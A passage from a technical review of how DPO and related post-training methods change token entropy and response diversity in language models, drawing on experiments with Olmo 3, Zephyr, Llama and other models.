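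Reports of larger reductions in entropy usually cover more training than DPO alone. Yang and colleagues sampled 50 responses per prompt from Llama models and calculated the branching factor, the effective number of plausible next tokens. It was two to five times lower in chat models than in base models, and at the start of a response it could fall from 12 to 1.2. But this compares models before and after all of post-training, so it doesn't show how much DPO contributed.

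Their results also make it harder to compare models whose responses differ in length. The branching factor usually declined as a response went on, including in base models. If DPO makes responses longer, the average over all tokens includes more of these late, predictable positions, so it can fall even if the model is no more certain at any position. Liu's limit of 100 tokens reduces this problem but does not remove it for shorter answers.

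### Why the findings differ

Measured entropy depends heavily on the text used. *From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) reports that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct had a median token entropy of 0.02 nats on its own chat responses and 1.74 nats on web text. Formatting and subject matter account for some of that gap. In a stricter comparison, five chat models answered the same 20 prompts, and each had lower entropy on its own answers than on those of the other four. The base version of Llama showed almost no such difference.

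G. and Lindsey also followed a 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model through its training stages. After SFT, the model had lower entropy on its own text than on other models' text only when the text appeared as the assistant's turn in a chat. When the text appeared as the user's turn or without chat formatting, the model had higher entropy on its own text. After DPO, it had lower entropy on its own text in all three formats. DPO therefore changed entropy by different amounts on different texts, so measuring entropy only on responses the model didn't write could miss much of a fall in entropy on its own responses.

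After DPO, entropy might rise along the chosen responses while it falls along the model's own answers. G. and Lindsey found that a model's next predictions become less certain after it reads tokens to which it had assigned low probability, and they traced this partly to an internal representation of surprise. Displacement makes the chosen responses less likely, so this effect should be stronger along them after DPO. This is a conjecture, and it cannot be a complete explanation, because the most likely next token gained probability along chosen responses in Ren and Sutherland's experiments.

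Training length explains part of the disagreement. Ren and Sutherland trained for eight epochs and saw probability become more concentrated, while Shi and colleagues trained for one epoch and saw entropy rise early and fall later. But Zephyr's DPO run also lasted one epoch, with a learning rate at most a tenth of Shi and colleagues' peak rate, and it ended with lower entropy than it started. A short run with a low learning rate therefore doesn't always stop while entropy is still rising. Either the two studies measured entropy on different texts or their models differed before DPO.

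The starting model could matter in two ways. If its distribution is already sharp, it has little entropy left to lose, so a modest shift towards alternatives can raise its entropy. The Command R models had been through instruction tuning before Shi and colleagues trained them, whereas Zephyr started DPO with about one nat per token. The starting model also determines which responses gain probability. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) argues that when both responses in a pair lose probability, a response that was already likely after SFT can gain it, even if it is wrong. SFT recipes vary widely. Karouzos and colleagues report, for instance, that the Instruct version of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 goes through two rounds of SFT before DPO, the second with about 2.2 million examples. To isolate the effect of starting sharpness, researchers would need to run the same DPO from several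 SFT checkpoints and sample from each resulting model.

β affects the size of the change more reliably than its direction. One of Won and colleagues' results makes this precise for an idealized dataset, in which the chosen responses are samples from the reference model and the rejected ones come from some other distribution π_l. With unlimited data, DPO then converges to

$$\pi^*(y) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\pi_l(y)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

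Suppose π_l is a sharper or flatter copy of the reference model, proportional to π_ref raised to a power a. The optimum is then proportional to π_ref raised to the power 1 + (1 − a)/β. If a is 1, the two sources are identical and the model does not change. If a is slightly above 1, the rejected responses are more concentrated than the chosen ones, and DPO flattens the model. If a is slightly below 1, the rejected responses are more varied, and DPO sharpens the model. A smaller β magnifies the change in either direction.

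A small change in a can determine whether entropy rises or falls. For the earlier four-response reference model with β = 0.1, setting a = 1.05 lowers the probability of the most likely response from 0.60 to 0.42 and raises entropy from 1.09 to 1.31 nats. Setting a = 0.95 raises that probability to 0.75 and lowers entropy to 0.80 nats.

The formula and the squeezing account predict that the same kind of data should concentrate a model. Rejected responses that are more varied than the model's own include many that the model assigns low probability, and pushing those down causes squeezing. Rejected responses that cluster on the model's most likely answers push its peaks down and spread probability out, as the smoothing account predicts. Real datasets are less tidy than these two cases. In UltraFeedback, for instance, neither the chosen nor the rejected responses follow a sharper or flatter version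 of the reference model's distribution. But the same loss and β can still raise entropy on one dataset and lower it on another, depending on where the rejected responses came from.

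## Training on the model's own responses compared with other responses

Training on responses sampled from the model affects entropy in two opposing ways. A rejected response that the model wrote is usually more probable under the model than one from another source, so lowering its probability concentrates the distribution less. But when a model keeps learning from its own responses, each update changes the data for later updates. Common answers keep appearing and rare ones drop out, so the distribution can become more concentrated with each round.

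### How likely the rejected responses are

The gap in likelihood is large. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *InCo-DPO*, scored responses by comparing the probability of each token y_t with that of a typical sampled token:

$$w = \exp\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\frac{\pi(y_t)}{\sum_v \pi(v)^2}\right)$$

Here T is the number of tokens in the response, and the denominator is the average probability of a token sampled at that position. The score is usually above 0.9 for a model's own responses and below 0.6 for responses from other sources. The denominator is also the sum of squares in the squeezing threshold, which is the level another token's probability must exceed in order to increase. For a typical token in a response with score w, the threshold is (1 − w) times that sum. For the same sum, the threshold is therefore four times as high at a score of 0.6 as at 0.9, so fewer tokens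 gain probability.

Yan, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *3D-Properties*, varied the source of the chosen and rejected responses separately. They trained Baichuan2-33B, a Chinese and English model, on mathematics problems for one epoch at β = 0.1. When the responses came from the model itself, GPT-4 picked the best of eight samples as the chosen response and the worst as the rejected one. Otherwise, the chosen responses were the dataset's reference solutions, and the rejected responses came from a weaker Qwen model. The table gives changes in average log-probability per token, in nats, and the share of test answers that GPT-4 gave full marks. Before training, that share was 25.7%.

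| Chosen from | Rejected from | Change in chosen | Change in rejected | Full marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model itself | Model itself | −0.003 | −0.004 | 29.9% |
| Dataset | Model itself | +0.158 | −0.073 | 29.2% |
| Model itself | Qwen | +0.002 | −0.313 | 28.2% |
| Dataset | Qwen | +0.057 | −0.078 | 28.6% |

Before training, the model gave tokens in its own rejected responses a geometric mean probability of about 0.70, compared with 0.33 for tokens in Qwen's. As Yan and colleagues expected, rejected responses lost the least probability when the model had written both the chosen and rejected responses. But chosen responses lost probability only in this setting.

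The margin also barely moved in that setting, widening by 0.001 nats per token compared with 0.13 to 0.32 in the others. Two samples from one model tend to be similar and hard to separate, so the decline may be small because the model learned little from each pair rather than because squeezing was weaker. The accuracy differences between the four settings are also close to the sampling error of about one percentage point for each score.

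Yan and colleagues repeated the experiment with the smaller Baichuan2-13B, but reused the larger model's responses and treated them as on-policy. The 13B model assigned the tokens in those responses an average probability of only 0.40, so the responses were at best approximately on-policy.

Training on the model's own responses does not prevent displacement, as Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment showed. In Tajwar and colleagues' simplified problem, the chosen and rejected responses also came from the reference model, and the chosen responses lost probability as the number of prompts grew. That probability went to responses outside the dataset.

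On-policy data does not always produce the better model. Wang and colleagues found that a lightly fine-tuned Mistral-7B did better on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of user instructions, after training on response pairs from the much stronger Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct than after training on its own. Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it, which had already had more post-training, did better with their own responses.

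### How the model's own samples feed back

It may seem obvious that a model trained on its own samples will become more concentrated, because it sees its favourite answers most often. But frequency alone does not have this effect. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, derived a more general version of Won and colleagues' formula for the optimum, with chosen and rejected responses drawn independently from any distributions π_w and π_l:

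$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Suppose the model generates both responses and a judge picks the better one. A common response then appears often among both the chosen and the rejected responses, so its frequency cancels in the ratio of chosen to rejected frequencies, and only its odds of winning remain. Real pairs are not independent, but the optimum under the Bradley–Terry model also depends only on rewards and the reference model, not on how often each response appears in the data.

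Concentration must therefore have another cause, such as a correlation between an answer's probability under the model and the judge's preference for it. If the judge tends to prefer the kinds of answers the model already gives, DPO makes those answers even more likely.

Another possible cause is a moving reference model. Some iterative methods replace the reference with the latest model after each round. If every round reached its optimum and the rewards stayed the same, the model after n rounds would be

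$$\pi_n(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y \mid x)\; e^{\,n\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where π_0 is the starting model. This is the optimum of a single round with β divided by n. For two equally likely responses, a 60% majority at β = 0.5 gives the preferred one 69.2% of the probability after one round and 98.3% after five. With a fixed reference, new samples change which responses the data cover but leave the ideal optimum where it was.

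When a kind of answer has become rare, a new batch of the model's samples may also miss it by chance, and then no pair can raise its probability directly. A fixed dataset still includes the same answers, however unlikely they have become. Such chance omissions may help explain why nearly all of GX-Chen and colleagues' reinforcement learning runs settled on one of two equally rewarded answers.

The loop is weaker if only the rejected responses come from the model, because the model's own samples never become its targets. Pan and colleagues found that training with fixed, high-quality chosen responses and newly sampled rejected ones essentially reduces to SFT on the chosen responses. The downward pushes on random samples from the current model cancel on average, which leaves only the push towards the chosen responses.

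Tajwar and colleagues consider some concentration of probability useful. They argue that on-policy sampling and negative gradients both make training mode-seeking, which means it quickly moves probability to a subset of high-reward responses. In one test, they rewarded a language model for short responses, which were unlikely under the reference model. On-policy DPO learned faster and reached a better result than offline DPO. When they instead rewarded responses close to the average length in the dataset, all the methods performed similarly.

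Their theory is weaker evidence about entropy. They show that, for a suitable dataset, the margin grows at least as fast with negative gradients as without them. But a wider margin can occur with either higher or lower entropy, as the four-response example showed.

### Offline, semi-online and online DPO from one starting model

Lanchantin and colleagues compared these regimes directly. They started every run from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and varied s, the number of training updates between refreshes of the model copy that writes the responses. This varies how stale the responses are, but a version of the same model writes them in every case.

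They also included group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method. GRPO samples several responses to a prompt, scores them and subtracts the group's average score from each score. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly an update raises or lowers the response's probability. Their GRPO runs used only responses from the current model.

The researchers trained separate models for mathematics and open-ended instructions. For mathematics, a program checked the final answers, and each DPO pair contained one correct and one incorrect response picked at random. The researchers skipped problems whose responses were all correct or all incorrect. For open-ended instructions, they took 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and paired the responses that a reward model scored highest and lowest.

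The table gives accuracy on two mathematics benchmarks and the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval, with GPT-4o as judge. All figures are percentages.

| Training | s | Math500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 47.4 | 33.9 | 32.0 |
| Offline DPO | ∞ | 53.7 | 36.4 | 39.4 |
| Semi-online DPO | 100 | 58.9 | 39.3 | |
| Semi-online DPO | 10 | 57.2 | 39.4 | 61.1 |
| Semi-online DPO | 5 | | | 58.5 |
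| Online DPO | 1 | 58.7 | 39.6 | 62.8 |
| GRPO | 1 | 58.1 | 38.8 | 59.1 |

Offline DPO improved the model, but refreshing the responses during training improved it much more. Refreshing them at every update was unnecessary. On Math500, the four methods other than offline DPO scored between 57.2% and 58.9%, with standard errors of more than one point. On open-ended instructions, training was too unstable when the responses were refreshed only every 100 updates. One pass through the prompts took only 32 updates, so the copy of the model that generated the responses would have fallen about three passes behind.

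Entropy fell sharply on mathematics under GRPO, online DPO and semi-online DPO. Average response length stayed stable, so length does not explain the fall. These runs lowered the likelihood of the model's own recent responses, which should limit squeezing, but entropy collapsed anyway.

Offline DPO showed no such fall in entropy, but as Lanchantin and colleagues caution, the measurement could have missed one because it used responses the current model had not written. Suppose a model opens its solutions in one of two ways with equal probability. Its token entropy averages 0.1 nats after the first opening and 1.0 after the second, so the average over long responses is about 0.55. If training raises the probability of the first opening to 95%, average entropy on new responses falls to about 0.15 nats. It stays near 0.55 on the old responses because half of them still begin the second way.

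On mathematics, the semi-online and online DPO runs also updated the reference model along with the copy, while the offline run kept it fixed. A moving reference lets probability become more concentrated, but it cannot be the only cause of the entropy loss, because GRPO also lost entropy with a fixed reference. However, GRPO's KL penalty had a weight of only 0.001.

### The difference between mathematics and open-ended tasks

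Entropy fell less on open-ended instructions. Lanchantin and colleagues suggest this may be due to more gradual improvement, non-binary rewards or the use of a reward model. Response length is an unlikely explanation. Answers to open-ended prompts grew longer during training because the reward model favoured long answers, and longer answers would tend to have lower average entropy because later tokens are usually more predictable.

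A larger β does not explain the smaller fall on open-ended instructions either, because β was 0.01 for those runs and 0.1 for mathematics. If each run had reached its optimum, the smaller β would have let the model concentrate its probability more. But the two tasks also used different optimizer settings, including a gradient limit ten times tighter for open-ended instructions, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the task.

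When Lanchantin and colleagues kept the reference fixed in online DPO on both tasks, entropy was still more likely to collapse on mathematics, so a moving reference does not explain the difference between the tasks. The fixed reference could also make response length collapse on mathematics. Early in training, the model's shorter solutions were more often correct, and in unstable runs it learned to write extremely short ones.

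### Falling entropy without falling likelihood

Earlier work had added a likelihood term to DPO to stop chosen responses from losing probability. Lanchantin and colleagues tried this in their semi-online and online mathematics runs, but it improved neither reward nor entropy. They attribute this to the chosen responses having lost little probability even without the term. Entropy had therefore collapsed without a substantial fall in chosen log-probabilities.

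This supports treating the two effects as separate, but log-probabilities measured during online training can hide displacement. Displacement concerns a fixed set of chosen responses, whereas online training uses new ones at every step. The average log-probability of responses sampled from a model equals minus its sequence entropy. As the model becomes more concentrated, its new samples therefore become likelier on average, and the chosen ones among them probably do too. The log-probability of the current chosen responses could stay steady while that of the early ones falls. To check for displacement, researchers would need to set aside some early chosen responses and score them again later.

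### Entropy bonuses during online training

The most direct response to falling entropy is to reward the model for keeping it high. Lanchantin and colleagues added average token entropy to the DPO objective when training on mathematics, with weights from 0.0001 to 0.0005. They tested several synchronization intervals but had difficulty keeping entropy stable throughout training.

A fixed weight on an entropy bonus has little effect if it is too small and can make entropy rise rapidly if it is too large. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (Jin, Gao and colleagues, 2025) instead used an adaptive bonus with GRPO. The bonus applies only when entropy is below a target. Its weight increases slightly at each step while entropy is below the target and decreases while entropy is above it.

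With this method, Qwen2.5-Math-7B had a token entropy of 0.197 nats for a target of 0.2, compared with 0.018 under ordinary GRPO. With the target set to the model's entropy before training, about 0.37, token entropy was 0.31. Average accuracy across five mathematics benchmarks was 45.4% with this higher target and 45.0% without the bonus, so preserving entropy did not reduce accuracy in that run. With the target of 0.2, however, accuracy was 43.1%.

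A model can also have high entropy because it gives probability to bad answers. *Beyond the Sampled Token* (Peng, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes a toy problem in which a model chose among four options three times in a row, and six of the possible sequences earned a reward. After training with plain GRPO, the model produced only one of the six. With an entropy bonus, it produced all six, but only 48% of its samples earned a reward. The bonus had spread probability over every option, including those that could not lead to a reward.

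### What reinforcement learning adds

Jin and colleagues used reinforcement learning to separate the effects of reinforcing good responses and suppressing bad ones. They trained the same Qwen model on either the tokens with non-negative advantages or those with non-positive advantages. The model had an entropy of 0.015 nats when trained on the non-negative tokens and 0.88 nats, well above the starting value, when trained on the non-positive ones. They conclude that reinforcing good responses is the main cause of entropy collapse.

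Their explanation is that training reinforces likely tokens more because they appear more often. Like the frequency argument about DPO, this is incomplete because the effects cancel on average when rewards are equal. Other analyses that Jin and colleagues discuss add the missing condition that entropy falls when likely tokens also tend to have high advantages.

Peng and colleagues found a similar ordering but a less favourable result for negative updates. During GRPO, the probability of sampled tokens converged with that of the most likely token, and the two converged further when training used only correct responses. Training only on incorrect responses slowed the convergence but did not stop it. The model's own samples still include some less likely tokens, so on-policy sampling reduces squeezing but does not eliminate it.

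DPO always gives both kinds of update equal weight in each pair, so neither experiment predicts how much entropy a model will lose under DPO. The experiments do show that avoiding unlikely rejected responses is not enough to prevent entropy loss, because reinforcing the chosen responses can still concentrate the model's probability on fewer responses.

Jin and colleagues also tested the effect of slightly stale data. GRPO can divide a batch of responses into parts and update the model once on each, so every part after the first was generated by a slightly older version of the model than the one being updated. Entropy was 0.118 nats with one update per batch, 0.023 with two and 0.018 with four. But more updates per batch meant more training steps on the same number of responses, so staleness may not have caused the lower entropy.

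The effect of extra updates on entropy reversed under another setting. GRPO usually limits how far updates can raise or lower a token's probability relative to the model that sampled it. When Jin and colleagues relaxed the upper limit, which let unlikely tokens with positive advantages gain more, entropy rose during training, and more updates per batch made it rise faster. Extra updates therefore amplified whatever change was already under way, and off-policy data do not always lower entropy. All these responses came from recent versions of the same model, so the result is weak evidence about responses from a different model.

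### Diversity over repeated rounds

Iterative DPO samples new responses after each round of training, so the model's probability can become more concentrated on a few responses with each round. *DIVE* (2025) describes this as a known problem and adds responses from all earlier rounds to the pool of candidates, so that answers the latest model no longer produces remain available for training.

*Progress or Regress?* (2024) found that diversity of wording, meaning and logic fell over successive rounds of both DPO and SFT, among correct and incorrect answers. DPO kept slightly more semantic diversity than SFT. Since SFT has no negative gradient, diversity can fall over repeated rounds without squeezing.

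The quality of the judge also matters. *Mind the Gap* (2024) studied Qwen-1.5-7B over rounds of self-improvement on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. It measured diversity by pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Pass@k did not decline when the true answers were used as labels, but it did when a larger but imperfect model was the judge, because on some questions Qwen concentrated on wrong answers that the judge accepted.

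This result is compatible with the entropy collapse in Lanchantin and colleagues' experiments, which also used reliable labels, because pass@k only measures whether at least one of k sampled answers is correct. A model can lose most of its alternative methods and wordings without any decline in pass@k if it still solves the same problems.

### Which regime loses entropy faster

Lanchantin and colleagues found that models trained on mathematics with semi-online DPO, online DPO or GRPO all lost a lot of entropy when the responses came from the current model or a recent copy. Their measurements are fairly good evidence that refreshing the responses less often, within the range they tested, does not prevent the collapse.

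Their measurements do not show whether offline DPO loses entropy more slowly. One could test this by sampling new responses from each trained model and measuring token entropy on those, or by measuring entropy only at the first response token, where every model has just the prompt as context. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (Tomihari, 2026) used the second method to track GRPO training on Pythia-2.8B and found that entropy fell steadily and samples became more similar in meaning and style.

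In the earlier example with two openings, raising the probability of one opening from 50% to 95% would lower first-token entropy from 0.69 to 0.20 nats, whichever responses the training used. First-token entropy would not reflect a loss of variety that begins later in the response, so researchers would still need to sample full responses.

A fair comparison would also have to treat the reference model the same way and use a common measure of progress. In Lanchantin and colleagues' experiments, online DPO gained 11.3 percentage points on Math500 and offline DPO only 6.3. If offline DPO turned out to have lost less entropy, that might simply be because it changed the model less. Comparing checkpoints with equal accuracy, or equal KL divergence from the starting model, would help separate this effect from that of the responses' source.

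Liu's measurements on Zephyr showed that offline DPO does not always preserve entropy. There was no online run from the same SFT checkpoint, so the measurements cannot show whether online or offline training would have removed more entropy.

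## How much diversity DPO removes in a full training pipeline

Developers usually train a pretrained base model with SFT, then DPO, and often reinforcement learning. Any of these stages can make the model's responses more alike, so measuring how much diversity DPO removes requires sampling from the model after each one. Karouzos and colleagues did this for Olmo 3, an open model family whose developers released a checkpoint from every stage.

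### Thirteen checkpoints from one base model

The comparison covers 13 checkpoints with 7 billion parameters each: the base model and 12 models trained from it. Three belong to the Think line, which writes out its reasoning before answering, and three to the Instruct line, which answers directly. Both lines go through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. The other six, called RL-Zero, were trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model.

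The Think and Instruct lines differ mainly in their data. Two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, generated the 2.3 million reasoning traces in Think's SFT data. Instruct's SFT starts from the Think checkpoint and uses examples from a wider range of sources.

The 15 tasks cover summarization, code, reasoning, instruction following, story writing and contested values. Most have 500 prompts, and each model wrote 16 responses per prompt. Karouzos and colleagues removed the reasoning traces before scoring, so the scores measure only the diversity of the final answers. They also sampled at a temperature of 0.6, which makes likely tokens even more likely. The scores therefore measure diversity in ordinary use, not the spread of the model's full distribution.

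The main measure is semantic diversity, the mean cosine distance between response embeddings. The Vendi score uses the same embeddings to estimate the effective number of distinct responses among the 16, from 1 if all are identical to 16 if none are alike. The lexical measure counts distinct sequences of one to five tokens and divides by the number expected from random draws to correct for length. Logical diversity uses a model that classifies whether sentences imply or contradict one another. It is 0 when the responses all imply each other, 1 when they are neutral, and above 1 when contradiction outweighs agreement.

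### What each stage removed

The table gives the change in semantic diversity at each stage, in percentage points of the base model's level, averaged over the 15 tasks.

| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | | | −7 | 93% |

Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference in DPO's effect to how much diversity remained after SFT. The Think line had already lost most of its diversity by then, so DPO could remove little more. Results for individual tasks in the Instruct line support this explanation. DPO removed 42 to 63 points on the five tasks where SFT left at least 80% of the base model's diversity, but only 2 to 13 points on the five where SFT left less than half.

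This cannot be the whole explanation, because DPO also removed a smaller fraction of the remaining diversity in Think (about a tenth) than in Instruct (more than a third). At Instruct's rate, Think would have lost 14 points instead of 4. One possible reason is a floor, since answers to the same question always share some content and the two lines ended at similar levels. The DPO data also differed.

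Karouzos and colleagues suggest another reason: in a collapsed model, the chosen and rejected responses both lie near the most likely output, so the updates are small. But other models wrote most or all of these responses, so they need not lie near Olmo's most likely output. DPO also clearly changed the Think model, whose average benchmark score rose from 70.1 to 72.7 at this stage, according to the developers' report, *Olmo 3* (2025).

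DPO raised semantic diversity in four cases. In Think, diversity rose by 1 to 5 points on two mathematics tasks and one coding task. In Instruct, it rose by 21 points on GSM8K, though reinforcement learning then lowered it by 37. Karouzos and colleagues take these cases as a sign that DPO can partly correct a distribution that SFT has narrowed.

The RL-Zero models kept nearly all of the base model's diversity but improved less. They solved 50% to 61% of GSM8K problems, compared with 93% for the final Think model and 80% for Instruct. A judge preferred their stories to the base model's only about half the time. They may have kept more diversity partly because training changed them less.

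Think reasons before it answers, which could also affect the comparison, so Karouzos and colleagues suppressed the reasoning and sampled again. They report that diversity did not recover on any task, but their summarization scores contradict this. After SFT, semantic diversity on CNN/DailyMail news articles was 0.083 with reasoning and 0.249 without it, close to the base model's 0.279. Quality also fell sharply, so some of the extra diversity probably came from bad summaries.

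### More varied words, more similar meanings

Post-training as a whole made Olmo's stories more varied in wording but more alike in meaning, and DPO alone often had the same effect. In Think, DPO raised lexical diversity on 13 of the 15 tasks and lowered semantic diversity on 12. In Instruct, it raised lexical diversity on 12 tasks and lowered semantic diversity on 14. On TruthfulQA, it raised Instruct's lexical diversity from 0.57 to 0.65 and lowered its semantic diversity from 0.33 to 0.16.

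The lexical score pools all 16 responses, so it also rises when each response repeats itself less. A model that keeps repeating one phrase scores low even if its 16 stories have different plots. Some of the increase may reflect less repetition within responses rather than more varied wording between them.

For code, whether DPO reduces diversity depends on how diversity is measured. Karouzos and colleagues compared the syntax trees of working programs, which represent the programs' structure. In the Instruct line, DPO raised this structural diversity from 0.59 to 0.67 on HumanEval and from 0.68 to 0.78 on MBPP, two sets of programming problems. Diversity measured with code embeddings fell on both.

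### Wrong answers and alternative right answers

A model loses some diversity simply by making fewer mistakes, and few users would object to that. To separate this loss from narrowing among correct responses, Karouzos and colleagues also measured semantic diversity among correct responses only, on six tasks with checkable answers. They attribute 83% of the diversity lost over the whole of post-training to such narrowing on IFEval, which tests whether models follow instructions such as length limits. The share was 57% to 64% in mathematics, 38% on MBPP and under 10% on HumanEval, where the base model's programs rarely worked.

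Their detailed scores allow the same comparison for DPO alone. The table shows the Instruct line before and after DPO.

| Task | Correct | Diversity, all responses | Diversity, correct responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 73% to 77% | 0.105 to 0.141 | 0.098 to 0.137 |
| MATH-Algebra | 56% to 51% | 0.132 to 0.071 | 0.110 to 0.067 |
| MATH-Geometry | 26% to 23% | 0.179 to 0.096 | 0.140 to 0.082 |
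| HumanEval | 63% to 73% | 0.112 to 0.095 | 0.109 to 0.095 |
| MBPP | 32% to 33% | 0.111 to 0.073 | 0.098 to 0.059 |
| IFEval | 79% to 79% | 0.172 to 0.154 | 0.171 to 0.155 |

On every task except GSM8K, the drop in diversity among correct responses was at least about 70% as large as the drop among all responses, so most of the variety DPO removed was among acceptable answers. On GSM8K, correct solutions became more varied, so new mistakes do not explain the increase in overall diversity. In the Think line, by contrast, diversity among correct responses rose by only 0.002 on each of the two mathematics tasks where DPO had raised overall diversity.

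The last two columns do not cover quite the same prompts, because the final one includes only prompts with at least two correct responses. The accuracy figures for mathematics are also doubtful. *Olmo 3* reports that DPO raised the Instruct model's score on the MATH benchmark from 65.1% to 79.6%, whereas Karouzos and colleagues found small declines on the benchmark's algebra and geometry problems. Their checker may have rejected some correct answers because of how they were formatted.

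### Prompts about contested values

Which answers disappear matters most when people disagree about values. Karouzos and colleagues used prompts from PRISM, which includes many contested topics. The Think and Instruct lines both ended with 78% less semantic diversity than the base model, one of the largest losses on any task. SFT removed 75 percentage points in Think and 65 in Instruct, while DPO removed 3 and 11.

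Logical diversity, by contrast, fell during SFT, from 1.09 in the base model to 1.04 in Think and 0.93 in Instruct. DPO then raised it slightly, to 1.07 and 0.97 respectively. Karouzos and colleagues interpret Instruct's final score, which is below 1, as a sign that its stances had become more uniform along with its phrasing. If they are right, that change happened during SFT, and DPO partly reversed it.

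Think's score stayed above 1, so its responses still contradicted one another on balance. Karouzos and colleagues say they cannot tell whether this reflects a real range of stances or incoherence. They also distinguish distributional diversity, the statistical spread of responses, from representational diversity, the presence of different perspectives. They measured only the first, so they can detect narrowing but cannot identify which perspectives were lost.

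Less varied wording or meaning does not by itself prove that a model expresses a narrower set of moral views. Suppose a model answers a question about assisted dying 16 times, and each answer sets out the main arguments on both sides. The answers will resemble one another and score low on semantic diversity. Sixteen answers that defend a single position with different examples could score higher. Testing whether the range of views has narrowed would require labelling the positions in each response and comparing them with the positions people hold.

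### Story writing in two earlier models

An earlier study found that DPO did the most damage. Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap: Conformative Decoding*, followed story writing through the training stages of OLMo 0724 and OLMo 2, two earlier models with 7 billion parameters from the same developers. (The self-improvement study on GSM8K in the previous section is a different paper with the same main title.)

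The experiment used 53 writing prompts from Reddit and sampled 50 stories for each at a temperature of 1. Every story continued the first 20 tokens of a human-written story, because base models otherwise often produced repetitive text or something other than a story. These openings themselves add some variety.

Recall and MAUVE fell most steeply during DPO. SFT had a smaller effect on both, and reinforcement learning had little effect. Recall is the share of human stories that fall within the region of embedding space covered by the model's stories, and MAUVE measures how closely the human and model stories match overall.

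Both measures compare the model's stories with human stories, pooled across all prompts. If a model's style moves away from that of Reddit writers, its recall can fall even if its stories still differ from one another. Peeperkorn and colleagues acknowledge that MAUVE also combines quality with diversity. But their measures of diversity within each prompt also declined from stage to stage, so a change in style is unlikely to be the full explanation.

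Karouzos and colleagues drew story prompts from the same dataset but found the reverse, with SFT removing more diversity than DPO. SFT removed 56 points of semantic diversity in Think and 49 in Instruct, while DPO removed 6 and 9. The studies differ in their models, training data, temperature, story openings and main measures, and any of these could explain the disagreement. DPO's share of the loss depends on the pipeline and the measure, so neither result gives a general figure for the method.

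### Entropy and diversity of meaning in finished models

These stage comparisons describe sampled responses and don't show how diversity of meaning relates to entropy. Cheng and colleagues examined that relationship in base and fine-tuned versions of several model families, on sentence completion, mathematics, coding and story writing. Fine-tuning generally lowered entropy. But after they controlled for model family, task, prompt and response length, entropy per token correlated with semantic diversity nearly three times as strongly in the fine-tuned models as in the base models. They infer that fine-tuned models convert uncertainty about tokens into differences in meaning more efficiently.

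The correlation between entropy and semantic diversity can strengthen even as diversity falls. Suppose a base model's diversity is about 0.5 on every prompt, and after fine-tuning it ranges from 0.1 on low-entropy prompts to 0.4 on high-entropy ones. Entropy now predicts diversity much better, but the responses to every prompt are more alike. Comparing the base and fine-tuned models also measures the effect of fine-tuning as a whole, so it cannot show what DPO contributed.

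A finished model can lose much of its token entropy while its answers still vary in meaning. After DPO, Zephyr had lost about a third of the base model's token entropy, but Liu found that all ten sampled answers fell into one cluster of meaning on only 4.0% of TruthfulQA questions, up from 0% for the base model and 1.5% after SFT. Liu's conclusion that DPO causes the collapse and SFT does not is too strong, since the average number of clusters fell by similar amounts at both stages. The final single-cluster rate also varied between models, from 0.5% for Tulu 3 to 28.5% for Qwen3-14B.

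A model can lose entropy without solving fewer problems. *Olmo 3* reports that the Think model had lower entropy after DPO than after SFT, but was more likely to solve a problem from AIME, a mathematics competition, at least once when given up to 32 attempts.

Response length complicates these comparisons. Cheng and colleagues warn that compressing a long response into a fixed-size vector can hide differences in meaning. A model that writes longer answers after training may therefore seem less diverse than it is. Karouzos and colleagues, however, found that length did not predict diversity across their tasks. For example, answers average about 140 words on both GSM8K and TruthfulQA, but semantic diversity is twice as high on TruthfulQA. Tasks therefore differ in diversity for reasons other than length, though length could still affect measured diversity when two models answer the same prompts.

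### Why stage comparisons cannot isolate a mechanism

Diversity could fall at the DPO stage because of squeezing, because a small β amplifies majority preferences, or because the model learns to imitate a narrow set of chosen responses. The Olmo 3 preference data make these causes hard to tell apart.

For Think, the developers generated the chosen responses with Qwen3 32B and the rejected ones with the much weaker Qwen3 0.6B, to create a consistent gap in reasoning quality. The dataset has 200,000 pairs, all off-policy. Instruct's dataset has about 260,000 pairs. It uses the same two models with their reasoning mode turned off, and adds multi-turn conversations and pairs ranked by a language model judge. The two lines differed in both their starting models and their DPO training pairs.

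Rejected responses from a weak outside model could plausibly cause squeezing if Olmo assigns them low probability. But Karouzos and colleagues did not measure the probability of the chosen or rejected responses, so their results cannot show whether squeezing or displacement occurred. Even if the chosen responses had lost probability, that would not establish what caused the loss of diversity, because displacement can occur with or without a loss of entropy.

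The chosen responses might reduce the model's diversity even without a negative gradient. In the Think line, a single model wrote all of them. One could test this by training the same SFT checkpoint on only the chosen responses and comparing its diversity with the DPO model's. The Olmo developers tried further SFT on responses from Qwen3 32B and found that it made the model worse, but the resulting model is not among the 13 checkpoints.

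The amount of DPO training was also uncontrolled. The developers trained for one epoch and chose the learning rate and dataset size by benchmark scores, after finding that stopping early improved results. A longer run on the same pairs might have removed more diversity. A cleaner experiment would train both SFT checkpoints on both preference datasets with identical settings, score a fixed set of responses throughout training, and sample new responses at the end.

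## Changes to training and what each one preserves

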